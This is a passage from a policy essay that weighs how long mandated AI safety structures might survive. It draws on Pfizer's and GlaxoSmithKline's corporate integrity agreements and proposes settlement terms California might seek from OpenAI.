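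Both laws could also become outdated without anyone changing them. They cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall outside the legal definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

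In older industries, too, a government can withdraw a requirement long after companies have built their organizations around it, as the OCC's plan to exempt 30 banks and the rewriting of American nuclear rules show. How companies respond depends partly on whether they have come to value the structure for its own sake.

### What drug companies kept after their agreements ended

American health care is a useful place to examine this question because the government often imposes compliance structures for a fixed number of years. When a drug maker or hospital company settles a fraud case, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services can exclude it from Medicare and other federal health programs, which would ruin most companies. The inspector general usually agrees not to exclude the company if it signs a corporate integrity agreement, which typically lasts five years.

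These agreements specify how a company must organize compliance. It has to appoint a compliance officer, form a compliance committee, train its staff, hire an outside reviewer and report to the inspector general every year. For some of these requirements, it pays a daily penalty if it fails to comply. Standard terms also require it to tell the inspector general soon after it changes the compliance officer's job or does anything else that would affect that person's ability to do it. If the company sells a business, the agreement normally binds the buyer too. No AI instrument has an equivalent of the notice requirement or the term that binds buyers.

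Pfizer signed a corporate integrity agreement with the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services in August 2009, as part of a $2.3 billion settlement over illegal marketing of the painkiller Bextra and other drugs. Pfizer's chief compliance officer had reported to the general counsel. The agreement required the compliance officer to report directly to the chief executive and barred Pfizer from making the position subordinate to the general counsel or the chief financial officer. The inspector general's office reasoned that senior managers should hear from compliance staff about what the company should do, as well as from lawyers about what it can do.

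The jobs of general counsel and compliance officer also conflict. A general counsel defends the company and may prefer that nobody write down a problem that could help the other side in court, while a compliance officer has to look for such problems. The hospital company Tenet let one executive hold both posts until 2003, several years after an earlier integrity agreement had ended. In 2006 it agreed to pay more than $900 million to settle claims that it had overcharged Medicare and other programs, and signed a new integrity agreement.

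Pfizer's obligations ran until 2014. It could then have put compliance back under the legal department, but it kept the two separate, and Rady Johnson, who had become chief compliance and risk officer in late 2013, stayed on the executive team. No agreement required this separation for more than three years, until Pfizer signed another five-year agreement in May 2018. It also paid almost $24 million to settle claims, which it denied, that it had used a charity to cover Medicare patients' share of the cost of its drugs.

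This is encouraging, but Pfizer had reasons to keep the structure besides believing in it. Investors and prosecutors had come to expect an independent compliance officer, and a company that dropped one would have looked bad in its next investigation. Pfizer would also have gained little by reversing the change, since the same people would have done the same work for a different executive.

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), by contrast, relaxed a rule on sales pay after it was no longer required to keep it. In 2011 it stopped paying its American sales representatives according to how many prescriptions they generated. Its 2012 integrity agreement, which accompanied a $3 billion settlement, required it to keep that policy until the agreement ended in 2017. In 2019 GSK brought back individual sales targets for some of its representatives to compete for experienced staff as it moved further into cancer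 drugs and other specialist medicines.

Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but their choices fit Repenning and Sterman's account of why firms cut preventive work. Pfizer kept a reporting line that cost it little, while GSK dropped a pay policy that put it at a disadvantage. For an AI developer, keeping a head of safety on the executive team would be like Pfizer's reporting line. Reserving computing power for safety research, or waiting two more months to release a model, would be more like GSK's pay policy, and a company would be more likely to stop doing either once the mandate ended.

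Pfizer's record also suggests that a compliance structure can achieve only so much. The company had signed an earlier integrity agreement in 2004 over how Warner-Lambert, a company it had bought, marketed an epilepsy drug. Prosecutors said in 2009 that Pfizer had been breaking the same laws in other parts of its business while negotiating that settlement. Pfizer signed two more agreements in the 14 years after the 2004 settlement. The 2009 reporting line may have prevented an unknown number of violations, but it did not keep Pfizer out of trouble. These agreements also deal mainly with fraud and marketing, where a compliance officer can compare conduct with a written rule, which is easier than looking for unknown dangers in an AI model.

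If Bonta's suit ends in a settlement, California could use this method to ask for a head of safety whom only the board can dismiss, a minimum budget, an outside reviewer and notice before OpenAI reorganizes its safety staff. An integrity agreement could serve as a model for most of these terms. The state would have less leverage than the inspector general, who can cut a drug company off from its largest customer. It would also have to decide how long each term should last, and the drug companies' experience suggests that the budget requirement should last longest.
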